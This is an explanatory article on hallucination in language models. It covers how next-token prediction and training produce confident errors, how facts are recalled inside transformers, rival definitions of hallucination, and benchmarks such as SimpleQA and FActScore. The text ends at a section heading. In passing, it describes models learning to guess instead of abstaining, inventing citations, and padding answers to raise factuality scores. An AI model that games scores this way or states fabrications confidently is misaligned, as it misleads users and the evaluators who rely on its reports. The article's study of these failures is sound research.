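# Hallucination in language models: why it is hard to define, measure and remove by editing weights

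## How a language model stores and produces facts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Many of their answers are correct, but others contain false statements in the same fluent, confident tone. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, although they disagree about which false statements count.

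On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, the last with its reasoning mode on, what "PGGB" stands for. All three answered wrongly. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A diagram in their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows an expansion that fits, the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots searched the web, so the wrong expansions came from the models themselves.

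### Predicting the next token

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still study because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the name "Pietro Mennea", which becomes the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

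Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks one, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

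The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "PGGB stands for" the token "Perfect" has a probability of 4% and "Production" 3%. If the model samples "Perfect", it predicts every later token given that word. It then produces a plausible continuation of a wrong beginning, and no step in the process checks whether the sentence is true.

### What training rewards

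The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, and current systems have far more. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make each token that actually came next more probable. It does this by reducing the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

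As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, no statement in the training text is labelled true or false. Training makes a sentence more probable because it occurs in the text, whether or not it is true. The objective therefore favours truth only to the extent that the text repeats true statements more regularly than false ones. The text gives the correct capital of France many more times than a wrong one, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling also follows patterns that recur constantly, and large models rarely make spelling mistakes.

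A stranger's birthday is different because nothing else in the text helps to predict it. If the birthday is absent from the training data and all 365 days are equally likely, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the days has an average loss of log 365, or about 5.9 in natural logarithms. A model that puts 90% on one arbitrary day and divides the rest evenly among the others has an average loss of about 8.2. Pretraining therefore favours the even spread, which reasonably reflects the lack of information. But the loop described above still has to produce a token. If it produces a date, that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and its wording will be no different from that of a correct answer.

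The model could continue with "I don't know", but pretraining makes that reply probable only where similar text contained it. False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues derive a tendency to hallucinate even from error-free data that include many "I don't know" replies. Their proof relies on facts that appear only once in the training data, and it needs assumptions discussed in a later section.

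Pretraining is only the first part of the process. Most developers publish little about the rest, so the best-documented case is an open one, the Olmo 3 family of the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a stage on long documents. The result is a base model, good at continuing text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, again in stages:

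- Supervised finetuning continues training on examples of prompts with suitable responses.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.
- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own responses and strengthens those that earn a reward, for instance for a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. During post-training, a developer can teach a model to decline a question. Scoring at this stage can also teach the model to guess, because a test that counts only right answers gives full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

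### One fact on its way through the model

Editing methods, which later sections take up, intervene at particular points inside the model, so it helps to see what lies between the prompt and the prediction. Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of layers. GPT-2 in its largest version has 48. On entry, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer adds something to that vector, and the vector as it stands at a given token and layer is the hidden state there. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, slightly simplified,

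new hidden state = old hidden state + a + m

The term a comes from attention, the only part of a layer that moves information from one token to another, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. The term m comes from the feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It consists of two matrices with a simple function σ between them:

m = W₂ σ(W₁ h)

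Here h is the hidden state, which in most designs already includes the attention term. The matrix W₁ turns h into a longer list of numbers, each the activation of one neuron, and the function σ damps or removes the negative ones. The matrix W₂ then turns the list back into a vector of the original length. Each active neuron contributes its own column of W₂ to this vector. Many researchers interpret this process as a memory in which the list entering W₂ is a key representing the subject, and the vector coming out is a value containing the information the model retrieves about it.

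A model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Geva and colleagues traced about 1,200 such prompts in each of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, by switching off parts of the computation and checking how this affected the prediction. They found that the models produce the answer in three steps.

The first takes place at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Beats Music". Layer by layer, the hidden state at that token accumulates information about the subject. This is visible when the hidden state is converted into its most probable vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, they include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the early MLP blocks reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it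 by less than 30%, so the early MLP blocks are the main source of the information.

In the second step, attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In the third step, which takes place in higher layers, attention at the last position extracts the one attribute that fits the relation from the subject's hidden state. On average, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th among the tokens in the subject's hidden state but first in the output of attention. Blocking the path from the subject to the last position in these layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

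This account is incomplete. Attention performed the final selection in only 68% of the GPT-2 prompts. In 30% of the selections in GPT-2, an attention component held the link between subject and attribute in its own weights, so the MLP blocks are not the only store. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used another kind of intervention and also found the MLP blocks decisive at the last subject token, but placed the effect in the middle layers. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their three steps describe successful recall in two old models and are less informative about failed recall. The arithmetic does carry over. The model performs the same multiplications for "PGGB" as for "Beats Music" and produces a probability for every token, whether or not the training text contained the answer.

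### Fact triples, calibration and abstention

Researchers who test or edit a model's facts need a standard form for them, and most use the fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The example above becomes (Beats Music, owned by, Apple). This form is convenient because a program can turn one triple into many questions and check the answers by matching a word. But triples are the researchers' notation, and nobody has found them written out inside a model. Much of what people ask a chatbot, such as why one company bought another, also doesn't fit this form.

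A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that if a model gives each of a hundred answers a 70% probability and 70 are correct, it is calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which 70. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Two models can both be right 90% of the time while only one gives low confidence to its errors and so warns its user.

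A model can signal confidence through the probabilities it assigns to tokens, through a statement such as "I am 80% sure", or by hedging or refusing to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals can disagree, and that a chatbot user normally sees only the text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the token probabilities of nearly all the base models tested were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, even in models with under a billion weights, as long as the models answered immediately. Calibration broke down when they reasoned through mathematics problems first. Instruction tuning and training on human feedback also tend to worsen calibration, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, even when they raise accuracy.

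A reply to a factual question can be right, wrong or an abstention, which declines to answer, as in "I don't know". An early version of *Why language models hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, describes a model that did not abstain when the prompt invited it to. The prompt asked for Kalai's birthday and requested a date only "if you know". In three attempts, an open model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The three different answers also suggest that the probability was spread thinly over many dates, which the text did not show.

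### Why there is no table to correct

Language models do not seem to store facts the way a database does, so a false answer may not come from a single wrong entry. In a database, every query about the capital of France reads the same entry. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether language models work this way. They followed 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model and asked for each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model had a single store, a fact it could produce in one format should be available in every other format it had already mastered. The fact was unavailable in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that allowed a test, and a larger model did no better, at 50.3%.

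They then looked in other models for the parts responsible. In one test on countries' official languages, they found a small set of neurons and attention components for each combination of fact and format. Switching off a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The facts were well known, and the sets may not contain everything the model uses. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the model storing one entry per fact.

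Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, reach a similar view by studying a model's layers. To complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", a model typically has to pass the name through several layers but can skip others. For about 80% of the facts they tried in two models with 8 billion weights, a second set of layers could also produce the answer. They do not know whether the models use these alternative sets in ordinary operation.

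*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), by contrast, describes single neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, that respond to one particular person or thing. Suppressing such a neuron removed recall about that subject but not about others, though the effect varied across model families. Even where the effect is clear, the neuron seems to control recall about the subject in general, without a separate place for each fact. How models store facts is still unsettled, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a mathematical study of how MLP blocks could do it, calls fact-storing blocks "poorly understood".

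This is why the problems of defining hallucination, measuring it and removing it by editing weights are connected. A language model's errors can be found only by asking it questions and checking the answers, whereas in a database one could count the false rows and correct them, and every later query would return the corrected entries. The model's measured error rate therefore depends on the questions, their format and the rule for calling an answer false. Whether an edit has removed a hallucination depends on the same choices. After a change to the weights, the model may answer "Who owns Beats Music?" correctly but still give the old answer to a multiple-choice version of the question.

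## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Counting hallucinations requires a definition, and researchers do not share one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% of these papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Researchers also use the word for departures from a source document, inconsistent reasoning and answers in which the model admits doubt.

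*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the disagreement with an example. A prompt contains the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, since it is true. Each uses the term as their field does, and these usages developed one after another.

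### From translation to question answering

Computer vision researchers were the first to use the term "hallucination", and they used it in a positive sense. It described programs that sharpen a blurred image or fill in a missing part, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). It later came to mean an error, such as a caption that mentions an object absent from the picture.

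In language research, the term "hallucination" began with machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives examples. In one, a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks became an English sentence that begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". In another, a sentence about a producer reaching 30 million pizzas in 1995 became repeated phrases about the United States.

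Raunak and colleagues also used an automatic test, adapted from the 2018 paper, that involves no judgement about the world. A program translates a sentence, puts one common word in front of it and translates it again. If the original translation was passable and the new one has almost nothing in common with it, the sentence counts as a hallucination. Of the 100 training sentences that the model had memorized most strongly, 51 failed this test for at least one of the added words, compared with 1 of 100 chosen at random. The test compares the new translation with the model's own earlier output, so it measures how easily a small change to the input disrupts the translation.

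In machine translation research, an ordinary mistranslation is not a hallucination. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) places hallucinations "at the extreme end of translation pathologies" and distinguishes them from hallucinations in summarization and question answering. Raunak and colleagues list mistranslated names as a separate fault.

Summarization researchers set a much lower threshold. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if it contains any run of words that the input document does not support. For each of 500 BBC articles, three annotators judged four machine-written summaries of one sentence and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations.

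Whether a statement is true doesn't matter under that definition. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. The journalist's summary added "2016", which was correct but still counts as a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues call such additions factual hallucinations and argue that they are acceptable when they improve a summary. But over 90% of the additions from outside the document were wrong, so accepting them is risky. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) later gave factual and non-factual hallucinations separate labels.

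The same line of work produced the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues turned this into a logical test, which became the standard version. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. If the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the source does not mention China, the addition is extrinsic, and it may well be true.

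The two versions sometimes give different results. One program's summary of the Goldsmith article referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article and the program combined them wrongly. But nothing in the article confirms or rules out that Khan had once been mayor, so the phrase is extrinsic by the logical test.

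Faithfulness means agreement with the source, and factuality means agreement with the world. The journalist's "2016" is factual but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful without being factual, if it repeats a newspaper's mistake. Ji and colleagues treat hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness. They count even a real person's email address, reproduced from the model's training data, as a form of hallucination because it was not in the input.

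This scheme fit question answering poorly, because a question asked on its own comes with no document to be faithful to. In 2022 Ji and colleagues reported that the field still had no standard definition and mostly treated world knowledge as the source. As chatbots spread, "hallucination" commonly came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. This is a large change from the translation sense, which would not have covered DeepSeek's expansion of "PGGB" as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", since that is plainly an attempt to answer the question.

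### One reply, several verdicts

The reply about Holmes claims that he is fictional and that he has no real address. If the reference is the passage, the claim about the address appears false and the claim that he is fictional has no support. If the reference is the real world, both claims are true. If the reference is Conan Doyle's stories, in which Holmes is a living man with rooms in Baker Street, both are false.

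In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for judging answers against another reference, the model's own training data. They define hallucination as inconsistency with either the training data or the input, and use "factuality" for agreement with the world. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 states that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had since hosted the Games, but it agrees with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. If the model instead names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, nothing in the training data supports the answer, and it is an extrinsic hallucination.

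Ji and colleagues call a statement an extrinsic hallucination if the input neither supports nor contradicts it. Bang and colleagues also require the statement to be inconsistent with the training data, and they widen "intrinsic" to include statements that the input neither supports nor contradicts.

Their main argument is that the two problems need different remedies, and a single score for both would not show which remedy had worked. Training a model to decline when it lacks the information prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while giving it access to current documents does add knowledge. They also point out that truth about the world can be hard to establish and is sometimes controversial, whereas the training data are a fixed body of text.

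However, that body of text is seldom open to inspection. Bang and colleagues therefore build their own questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and ask about invented things that no training data could contain. Under their definition, a claim is not a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a popular myth from the web is not hallucinating. Separating such errors from hallucinations helps a developer who wants to know why a model goes wrong, but it doesn't help a user who relies on the myth.

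Applied to the Holmes reply, the usages described so far give these verdicts:

| Usage | What the reply is checked against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The source, for any connection at all | No hallucination |
| Maynez and colleagues | The passage | Hallucination, but a factual one |
| Ji and colleagues | The passage | "No real address" intrinsic, "fictional" extrinsic |
| Open question answering | The world | No hallucination |
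| Bang and colleagues | The passage and the training data | Intrinsic hallucination, though true |

Much of the disagreement is about what a model should do when two sources conflict. HalluLens gives an example similar to the Holmes case. A document in the prompt places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues count this as a hallucination, and the user's wording supports them, but the Holmes prompt did not include the words "according to the passage". A tenant who pastes in a lease and asks when the rent is due wants the date in that lease, even if most leases set a different one, but someone who pastes in a rumour and asks about it may be better served by a correction. Bang and colleagues accept that which source should take priority depends on the application.

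Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can also depend on what information the model had. Suppose the software around the model had removed the passage to save space, so the model received only the question. Its reply would then be a sensible answer to an unusual question, although it would still contradict the text the user supplied. An evaluator can blame the model or the software, but has to decide which one they are testing. The Tokyo answer raises the same issue, because training cannot give a model information about events after its training data ends.

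Even with a fixed reference, someone has to decide what the reply asserts. If "no real address" means that no actual person lives at 221B Baker Street, a passage about a fictional character does not contradict it. Readers also disagree about much plainer sentences. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, recalls a basketball report that said the Bucks' "frontcourt" did most of the damage. Some readers called this a hallucination and others did not, because they disagreed about whether the frontcourt is three players or two. He also asks whether describing a tourist attraction 10 km away as close is a hallucination.

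The model might instead have hedged, with "I'm not sure, but I think he is fictional", or abstained, with "I don't know". Kim and colleagues want neither to count as a hallucination, because both warn the reader, while a confident error gives no reason to check. When they surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 agreed that researchers should separate confident errors from hedges and abstentions, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

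If hedged statements never counted as hallucinations, a model could avoid every hallucination by putting "I'm not sure, but" in front of everything it produces. Liu and colleagues treat the hedge as part of the claim, so "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true". They would evaluate a hedged claim only if it is definite enough to be proved wrong, as in "X is 70% likely to be true". But a single outcome cannot show that a 70% estimate was wrong; that takes a test of calibration over many answers. Some abstentions also contain claims. For example, "The passage does not mention where Holmes lives" declines to answer, but it is false because the passage does mention it.

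### What the model "knew", and what to call the error

Some researchers would also consider whether the model could have given the right answer. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 19 of the 24 authors put this question, whether the fact is missing from the model or only badly used, above every other aspect of hallucination. Since nobody can look a fact up inside a model, Kim and colleagues propose a test of behaviour. They ask the same question in its original wording and then with paraphrases, different instructions and different settings for choosing tokens, none of which add information. If the original answer was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

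- A semantic illusion, if any of the variants produces the right answer.
- A confabulation, if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty.
- Expressed uncertainty, if none does but the model expresses uncertainty at least once.

One proposal counts only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. Separating the two has a practical purpose, because better prompting may correct an illusion, while a confabulation probably needs new information or retraining.

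These labels, however, apply to questions rather than to the individual answers users receive. Suppose a model gives a confident false answer to the original question, says "I don't know" to one of the paraphrases, and never gets it right. The question is labeled expressed uncertainty, so the false answer doesn't count as a hallucination, even for a user who saw only that answer. Conversely, if the model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers some paraphrase correctly, the question is labeled a semantic illusion, although the user received no false statement.

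The wording of the prompt affects how many errors count as hallucinations. When Kim and colleagues used prompts that asked only for an answer, 98% of the questions that the models first got wrong counted as hallucinations. The share fell to 68% after they added one instruction that permitted "I don't know". The weights were the same, and nearly all of the drop came from cases that moved from confabulation to uncertainty.

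Luck is another difficulty, because one right answer counts as proof that the model had access to the fact. If a model is guessing, with an independent 5% chance of being right on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in ten attempts and about 79% in thirty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that adding variants can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, and they treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit. The test also has the problem that Elhelo and colleagues found. A model can often produce a fact in one format and not in another, so whether it "knew" the fact may not have a yes-or-no answer.

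The question of what the model knew also underlies a dispute over the word "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Ji and colleagues defend borrowing the term because hallucinated text, like a hallucinated voice, is hard to tell from the real thing. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, find it misleading, and cite an argument by Smith and colleagues that the word makes sense only if language models perceive something. Taken literally, the word suggests that the model misperceives its input. That fits a summarizer that reports a missed target as exceeded, but not a model that gives a wrong birthday when the prompt contained nothing to misread.

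Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the medical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. The term implies that the cause is a gap in memory, so the natural remedy is to supply the missing fact. It fits the invented expansions of "PGGB" well. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that no rewording corrects, because they think the clinical sense does not fit a model that answers a paraphrase correctly. For errors that rewording does correct, they borrow a psychological term for a similar mistake in people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

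Berberette and colleagues add more psychological labels, including source amnesia, which means forgetting where one learned something. When they asked an open model, LLaMA-2 7B, to describe detritivores and then to cite a source, it named and summarized a paper that does not exist. The label fits the behaviour but may not fit its cause, because a person with source amnesia once knew the source, whereas the model may never have stored one.

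In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater propose a harsher term. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, not an intention to mislead. On this account, ChatGPT produces true and false answers in the same way, and calling only the false ones hallucinations hides this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how reliable users find a model, treats such objections as substantive rather than merely terminological.

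The description of language models as indifferent to truth fits pretraining, in which no statement is labeled true or false, better than it fits the trained model. The token probabilities of base models are often well calibrated, so something in the model varies with whether an answer is right. Developers can also reward correct answers or abstentions in later training. If indifference to truth causes hallucination, changing those rewards is a more promising remedy than adding facts one at a time.

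None of these names has replaced "hallucination". Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", which implies less about the cause. Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to ban or replace "hallucination" because the term is so entrenched.

### The definition of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues propose to keep the word and make every user of it declare the choices. They start from a reference world model, W = (S, H, R). S is a set of possible states of the world. H is a set of possible histories, such as instructions, conversations or logs. R is a set of rules that fix which combinations of state and history are admissible. The name suggests something elaborate, but W can be a single document, a database, a simulator or the official list of Nobel Prize winners. For an input x, three further components come into play:

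- The view V(W, x) picks out the part of the world that is relevant to the input. In the authors' examples, it is what the model can see.
- The conflict policy P determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function T(x, c), which depends on W and P, assigns to each claim c the value true, false or unknown.

Let y be the model's output and C(y) the set of atomic claims in it that the user can observe. Then

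y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

In one example, a news article reports that TechCorp's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The model's summary gives the revenue correctly but adds that the company exceeded expectations and that its chief executive praised its strong performance. W is the article, V is the whole article, and P makes the article the only authority. T returns true for the revenue and false for the other two claims, so the summary contains hallucinations. Another example has no source document. Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. V is empty because the model answers from memory, but W still contains the official record, so T returns false for the claim.

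The definition also covers agents, which are programs that act. Suppose an agent is told to click "Submit" on a web form that has only "Confirm Payment" and a cancel button. If it says it will now click the Submit button, it falsely implies that the page has one. The agent's history can matter too, since the truth of "the agent can see the object" may depend on whether it has already opened a door. In games and simulations, a program can compute T exactly, and the same group's benchmark, HalluWorld, relies on this.

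The definition allows either verdict on the Holmes reply. The reply hallucinates if P puts the passage first, because "no real address" is then false, but not if P puts facts about the world first. Liu and colleagues accept that a conflict policy may be subjective and ask only that evaluators state theirs. When a company reports 40% fewer hallucinations, a reader who knows W, V and P can tell whether the figure concerns summaries that stick to their source or answers that are true. But stating a policy does not show that it was the right one to choose, and open questions have no complete W to consult. Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded and dated substitute, such as a particular copy of Wikipedia, so that a label records agreement with that copy rather than truth.

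The claim to unify earlier definitions holds only with an extra assumption. Ji and colleagues call a statement an extrinsic hallucination if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. T returns "unknown" for such a statement, but the definition requires "false". If the TechCorp summary had added that the company employs 9,000 people, a summarization researcher would object, but the addition would not count as a hallucination under the definition. An evaluator can fix this by adding a rule to R that anything the source omits is false. However, that rule would also make the journalist's correct "2016" count as false, and it would remove the distinction between contradicting a source and adding to it.

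The formula also does not match its stated purpose. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, and to exclude cases in which a model is uncertain but training or prompting has taught it to sound confident. But the formula examines only the observable claims, so the same false sentence gets the same label in both cases. The condition also leaves out V, what the model could see. V helps to explain an error and shows whether better document retrieval might prevent it, but the false claim in the Nobel example counts as a hallucination even though V is empty.

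Because one false claim is enough, the definition treats a biography with one wrong date among twenty claims the same as a biography in which all twenty are wrong. Reiter objects to yes-or-no labels of this kind because errors differ so much in the damage they do. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting may change the treatment, but wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably will not. He would therefore sometimes prefer a system that makes more errors in total but fewer serious ones.

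The definition does not cover omissions. A summary that gives TechCorp's revenue but leaves out the missed target and the 8% fall in its share price contains no false claim, but it could still mislead an investor. Kees van Deemter's 2024 article *The pitfalls of defining hallucination*, in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, examines existing classifications of hallucination and omission in systems that turn data into text, and proposes a synthesis based on logic. In logical terms, a text adds something if it does not follow from the data, and it omits something if the data do not follow from it. The same text can do both. Nearly every useful summary leaves something out, though, and logic does not determine which omissions matter.

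Everything else depends on C(y), the set of claims extracted from the output, and Liu and colleagues leave that extraction to whoever designs the evaluation. In an example from Reiter, a medical summary contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". An evaluator who treats these as two claims and doesn't have the patient's records has to mark each one unknown, and so finds no hallucination. If the evaluator extracts them as a single claim, it is false whatever the records contain.

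The other example comes from a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the opposing team. An evaluator who checks only the literal claims finds no error, while one who also checks what most readers would infer, that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, finds a hallucination. Reiter would count any statement that leads people to believe something untrue, which requires evaluators to judge what readers will infer as well as what the words state.

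## Labelling a single answer

After choosing a reference, an evaluator labels an answer in five steps: choose the question, split the answer into claims, find evidence for each claim, grade the claims and combine the grades. Suppose that a user asks for a biography of Ada Lindqvist, an invented botanist, and the model replies:

> Ada Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1871. She studied at Lund and joined an expedition to Greenland in 1899. She described twelve new species of moss, played chess and died in Stockholm.

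The reference, an encyclopaedia article, dates the expedition to 1901, doesn't mention the moss or the chess, and confirms everything else. Evaluators who agree on all of this can still score the biography at 70% or 90%, or label the whole of it hallucinated.

### Choosing the questions

The easiest way to avoid disputes over whether an answer is correct is to ask questions that have only one correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each must have a single, indisputable answer that does not change over time, so the question writers had to ask "which city" rather than "where". A second person answered each question independently, and the team discarded the question if the two answers differed. *The FACTS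 Leaderboard* (2025) also restricts its questions about recalled knowledge to stable facts, and accepts only answers that appear in Wikipedia, which models have probably seen in training.

Both tests also select for difficult questions. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Easier tests soon stop distinguishing between models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that this has happened to TruthfulQA, an older set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Because SimpleQA filters for difficulty, a model's error rate on it probably overstates how often the model errs on the questions people usually ask.

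The filter also tends to keep faulty questions. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and the filter keeps it. When Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions, 28 of the answers differed from the reference because of real faults, and they estimate that about 3% of the set is faulty. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when the Pacific National Exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015.

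Haas and colleagues found more problems in SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions. It had contained 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and a third of all its answers were dates, so a model that was weak on dates would do badly. Many of the cuts reduced such repetition and imbalance. Others had nothing to do with quality and removed questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers. At one stage the team compared sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and removed 145 (12%) because they were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. This figure is not directly comparable with the 3% estimate, because the team had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which probably raised the share of faulty ones.

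### Splitting the answer into claims

SimpleQA avoids the second step by asking for one fact at a time. For longer answers, later methods follow the pattern set by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) in *FActScore*. They collected biographies of 183 people from the language models InstructGPT and ChatGPT and from Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web. Whole sentences were too coarse to grade, because an average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 claims and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. They therefore used InstructGPT to split the sentences into short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the results. The average biography contained 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system.

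The Lindqvist biography splits naturally into ten claims: she was Swedish, was a botanist, was born in Uppsala, was born in 1871, studied at Lund, joined an expedition to Greenland, did so in 1899, described twelve new species of moss, played chess and died in Stockholm. The article supports seven (70%), contradicts one and leaves two open. A different splitter might keep "joined an expedition to Greenland in 1899" as one claim, which is false as a whole, so the supported share would fall to six out of nine, or 67%. If the splitter instead adds that she was a scientist, a woman and a European, the share rises to ten out of 13, or 77%. A model could also raise its score by padding its answers with safe statements.

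Splitting can also lose meaning that depends on a neighbouring sentence, as in the basketball report that led readers to put Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team. Liu and colleagues argue that HaluEval, a large test set from 2023, needs to be more explicit about which claims it evaluates. They also find some cases ambiguous, especially those that combine several facts, because neither the reference nor the information available to the model is clear enough.

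*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) has 10,923 prompts across nine tasks and adapts the unit to the task. For code, the units are the software packages it imports, and for a list of scientific references they are the titles. A simple program can extract package names, with little room for dispute about where one claim ends and the next begins. For summaries and simplified texts, though, *HALoGEN* still uses a language model to split the text into units.

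### Finding the evidence

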